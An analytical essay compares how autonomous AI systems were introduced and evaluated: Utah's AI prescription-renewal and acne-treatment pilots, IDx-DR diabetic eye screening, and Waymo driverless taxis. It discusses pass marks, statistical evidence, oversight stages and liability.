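Agreement of 91% would not meet Legion's pass mark, but it may be about as much as doctors can achieve. The State of Utah reported in slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If two doctors disagree on 9% of files, a machine that made no mistakes could fail a 98% test because the doctors' judgments vary. So a pass mark for agreement makes sense only if someone has measured how often the reviewers disagree with one another.

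High agreement wouldn't prove that the renewals were right either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The sample was also small, and the reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a specialist has told a patient to stop taking a drug, but the patient doesn't mention it and the database still lists the prescription. The AI recommends a renewal, the doctor sees the same record and agrees, and the shared mistake counts as a success. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may also be too ready to accept it.

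In a stronger test, independent doctors who didn't know the AI's answer would review the full medical record, and researchers would then follow the patients to see who became ill. The state has started an independent evaluation.

### The safety report and the red team

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and its doctors disagreed and rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

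This is only mildly reassuring. A patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not connect that with a prescription renewal, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety. Doctronic also rated only the cases where the system and the doctor disagreed, so its analysis couldn't include mistakes that both had made.

An outside red team, which deliberately tried to make the system misbehave, found potential weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits blocked controlled drugs. That conclusion is reasonable for patients who report their symptoms honestly, but less reassuring for people who have learned which answers produce a prescription. Some medicines on the drug list can be harmful if misused, even though they are not controlled substances.

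### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. In a signed letter, 11 of its 14 members complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

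The reply addresses the danger to patients in phase one but not the board's main worry, which was renewals without a doctor. Phase one protects patients only while it lasts, and in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The board described refills as doctors should handle them, but the state later noted that in practice a clinician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little individual review.

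By October the pilot had still not reached the second phase. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor had to approve every renewal the system proposed. Doctronic had therefore not yet decided anything alone, in the sense used here. The original agreement also ran out that month, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

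### Missing records and riskier drugs

The board's criticism led to changes. In May the office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's electronic health record. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, while a health record can also show kidney function, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that such records matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have. But it advised against making them compulsory. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without them, and by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could shut out the people who most need the service. The office preferred that Doctronic recommend sharing the record or booking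 a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declined.

This repeats the argument about double standards, which has some force here because a patient who can't get a refill may stop taking her medicine. The office cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. But many people stop because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, so the figure doesn't show how many lives faster renewals would save. The office also admitted that the comparison with emergency rooms and pharmacies is imperfect, since an emergency room doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her.

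The memo also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and recent or planned operations. A "yes" to any of these would send the case to a doctor. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test. This requirement seems inconsistent with the memo's claim that the approved list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

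### Who answers for a bad prescription

In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, six months of fees would come to very little. In its memo, the office called for removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Its published rules now forbid companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and require them to insure against it or set aside their own funds. Patients keep their ordinary right to sue.

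Every prescription also carries a licensed doctor's name. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as a guarantee that a professional is accountable for each order, and adds that licensing standards are unchanged. Under the Doctronic agreement, though, the state won't enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor whose only role was as the named prescriber. A harmed patient could still sue, but the state would have given up one of its usual ways of making that doctor careful.

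The waiver is defensible, because disciplining a doctor for a renewal she never saw would be unfair. Making the company plainly responsible would be simpler, since it controls the system and profits from it. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a supplier substantially changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

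### Acne and the case for a short first stage

On 5 October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system choose new treatments. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of an adult's face, scores the acne and can prescribe one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician checks each prescription before the patient gets it. The system then prescribes by itself for another 400 patients, and a physician reviews those decisions every week. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of its decisions once a month.

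The state's conditions are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement and must not have missed any "hard stop", a feature such as pregnancy or severe acne that excludes a patient. A serious failure must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and puts every prescription back under human review. The company also met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the checks.

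If 100 patients were treated without a harmful error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. After 500 such patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. The pass mark for agreement is less strict. If doctors disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the system would have exactly 95% agreement, but its long-run rate of disagreement could be around 10%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That would be far stronger evidence if independent doctors had established the right answers, but the company's figure alone doesn't show whether they did.

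A first stage this short is defensible for acne cream, though it would be reckless for blood thinners. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients usually notice these within days and can stop using the cream, and they also check in weekly. Some of the products are sold without a prescription. The same 3% therefore means much less expected harm than it would for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. The state likewise demands more evidence when an error would do more harm or be harder to undo.

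The argument is weaker if the app mistakes another disease for acne, because a cream could delay the right treatment. Monthly checks might take a long time to expose such rare mistakes. If a month had 1,000 prescriptions and five serious errors, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The company could find more of them by also reviewing every patient who isn't getting better.

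Both Utah systems can approve treatment but send doubtful cases to a doctor. This resembles letting the benefits machine grant applications while officers decide refusals. But a wrongly approved medicine can hurt the patient at once, whereas a wrongly granted benefit rarely does. If people decide only the refusals in medicine, the machine may be left with the riskier decisions.

### An eye test with an independent answer

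Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness. Treatment works best early, so patients need regular screening, but many don't get it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, a system that decides from photographs of the eye whether the patient needs a specialist. Ordinary clinic staff take the photographs, and no doctor interprets them.

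The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 American primary care sites. A specialist reading centre independently made the diagnoses against which the system was judged, using wider photographs and scans that the system didn't have. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. Both figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had set in advance. The company that made the system, which Abràmoff had founded, also paid for the trial, so the outside reading centre and the fixed targets are especially important. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI system to get such approval in any field of medicine.

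Among 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 of whom have the disease, those rates would mean 13 missed cases and about 84 unnecessary referrals. A specialist examines the referred patients and can correct the mistake. A missed patient should be tested again in a year. Since the disease usually develops slowly, many would still get treatment in time, though not all, and someone who skips the next appointment loses that second chance to have the disease detected.

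Results from one system don't carry over to others. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening systems on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 American veterans. Individual systems detected between 51% and 86% of diseased patients, and most did no better than the human graders. Because the study kept the systems anonymous, a clinic couldn't use it to choose a supplier, but the results are a reason to test any system on the clinic's own patients and cameras.

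The largest benefit of AI eye screening may come from convenience. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye test at their usual clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the test, while only 22% of the second group completed an eye exam. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 then saw an eye care provider. A machine slightly less accurate than a specialist could still find more disease if far more people take the test.

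Use has grown slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023) found that American insurers had received somewhat more than 10,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease by mid-2023, although over 30 million Americans have diabetes. Rival systems have since reached the market, but approval alone hasn't made autonomous screening routine. A clinic still has to buy the camera, train staff, get paid for the test and find specialists to see the people it refers.

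### How many miles prove a car safe

Researchers could gather the main evidence on machine eye screening before anyone relied on it. They can't do the same for deaths involving driverless cars, because fatal crashes are too rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three again, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09, times 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

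Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel by September 2025. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Injuries are much more common, so they allow a useful comparison sooner. In Waymo's own analysis of those miles, the rate of crashes with serious injuries was about 90% lower than for human drivers.

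In a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared the first 56.7 million of these miles with human driving in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. However, the researchers had to estimate how many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, and the figure for serious injuries rested on few cases. The results also come mainly from city streets in mild weather, so they don't show how the cars would do on icy rural roads.

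Insurance records also suggest that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and they depend less on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two injury liability claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. The advantage was nearly as large against drivers of new cars with modern safety features, which partly answers the objection that the human average includes old cars. Swiss Re didn't compare Waymo with drivers who are always sober and careful, which would be closer to the standard in British law.

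Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, despite their good average record. American drivers must stop when a bus is letting children off, but the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded around 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025. Some of the violations came after Waymo had tried to correct the software, and in December it recalled about 3,000 vehicles for another software change. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and regulators opened a further investigation.

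The cars share their software, so the company can correct all of them at once if the correction works. The average injury rate gave almost no warning of the problem with school buses, because none of the cars had hit a child at the time.

### Comparing the three handovers

| | Prescriptions in Utah | Eye screening | Waymo's driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | So far, mainly agreement with doctors | Diagnosis by an independent reading centre | Crashes and injuries per mile |
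| Speed of feedback | Days for a skin reaction, perhaps months for a missed interaction | Soon after a referral, a year or more after a missed case | Immediate for a crash, but many years for a death rate |
| Whether people can undo an error | Usually for acne cream, not always for heart drugs or blood thinners | Usually, if the patient returns for screening | No, for a death or severe injury |
| Who answers for harm | The company and the named doctor, with some limits on licensing discipline | The maker has accepted liability for its system's diagnoses | Mainly the company that runs the cars |

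The eye system followed the steps most closely. Its makers defined the right answer, fixed the pass marks and had outsiders establish the diagnosis before the system went into use. Utah chose a smaller task and a careful sequence of stages, but it began without a numerical pass mark for Doctronic and still has no published patient outcomes. Staged review alone can't make up for these gaps, since reviewing more cases of the same kind would only measure agreement more precisely.

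Waymo had to learn partly on public roads, where the people in other cars hadn't agreed to take part. It moved from cars with safety drivers to cars without them, and from one city to the next. It had no practical way to gather all the evidence about deaths first. The justification for testing on public roads therefore depends on using injuries and near misses as early warnings, and on stopping when they reveal a fault. The school bus violations were such a warning, and they continued after Waymo first tried to fix the problem.

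Responsibility is clearest when one company controls the whole system. The maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance and has argued that the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for its errors, rather than the clinic using it. Waymo owns and insures its fleet, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that a passenger drove badly. Traffic law took longer to adjust. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of a violation, because there is no driver to ticket.

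None of the three systems can fully explain each decision, but the effects differ. A patient referred by the eye system mostly needs to know whether she has the disease, which a specialist can check. A patient whose refill request goes to a doctor can ask the doctor. Someone who gets a harmful refill needs to know more, including which facts the system had and whether it asked about her symptoms. Doctronic must log each decision point, and those records could show this even if they can't fully explain the model's judgement.

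Passengers seldom need an explanation when a driverless car changes lanes, but investigators need one when it hits someone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Investigators found that it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and they could identify this fault without explaining the whole system. The larger failure was that Cruise didn't at first tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.
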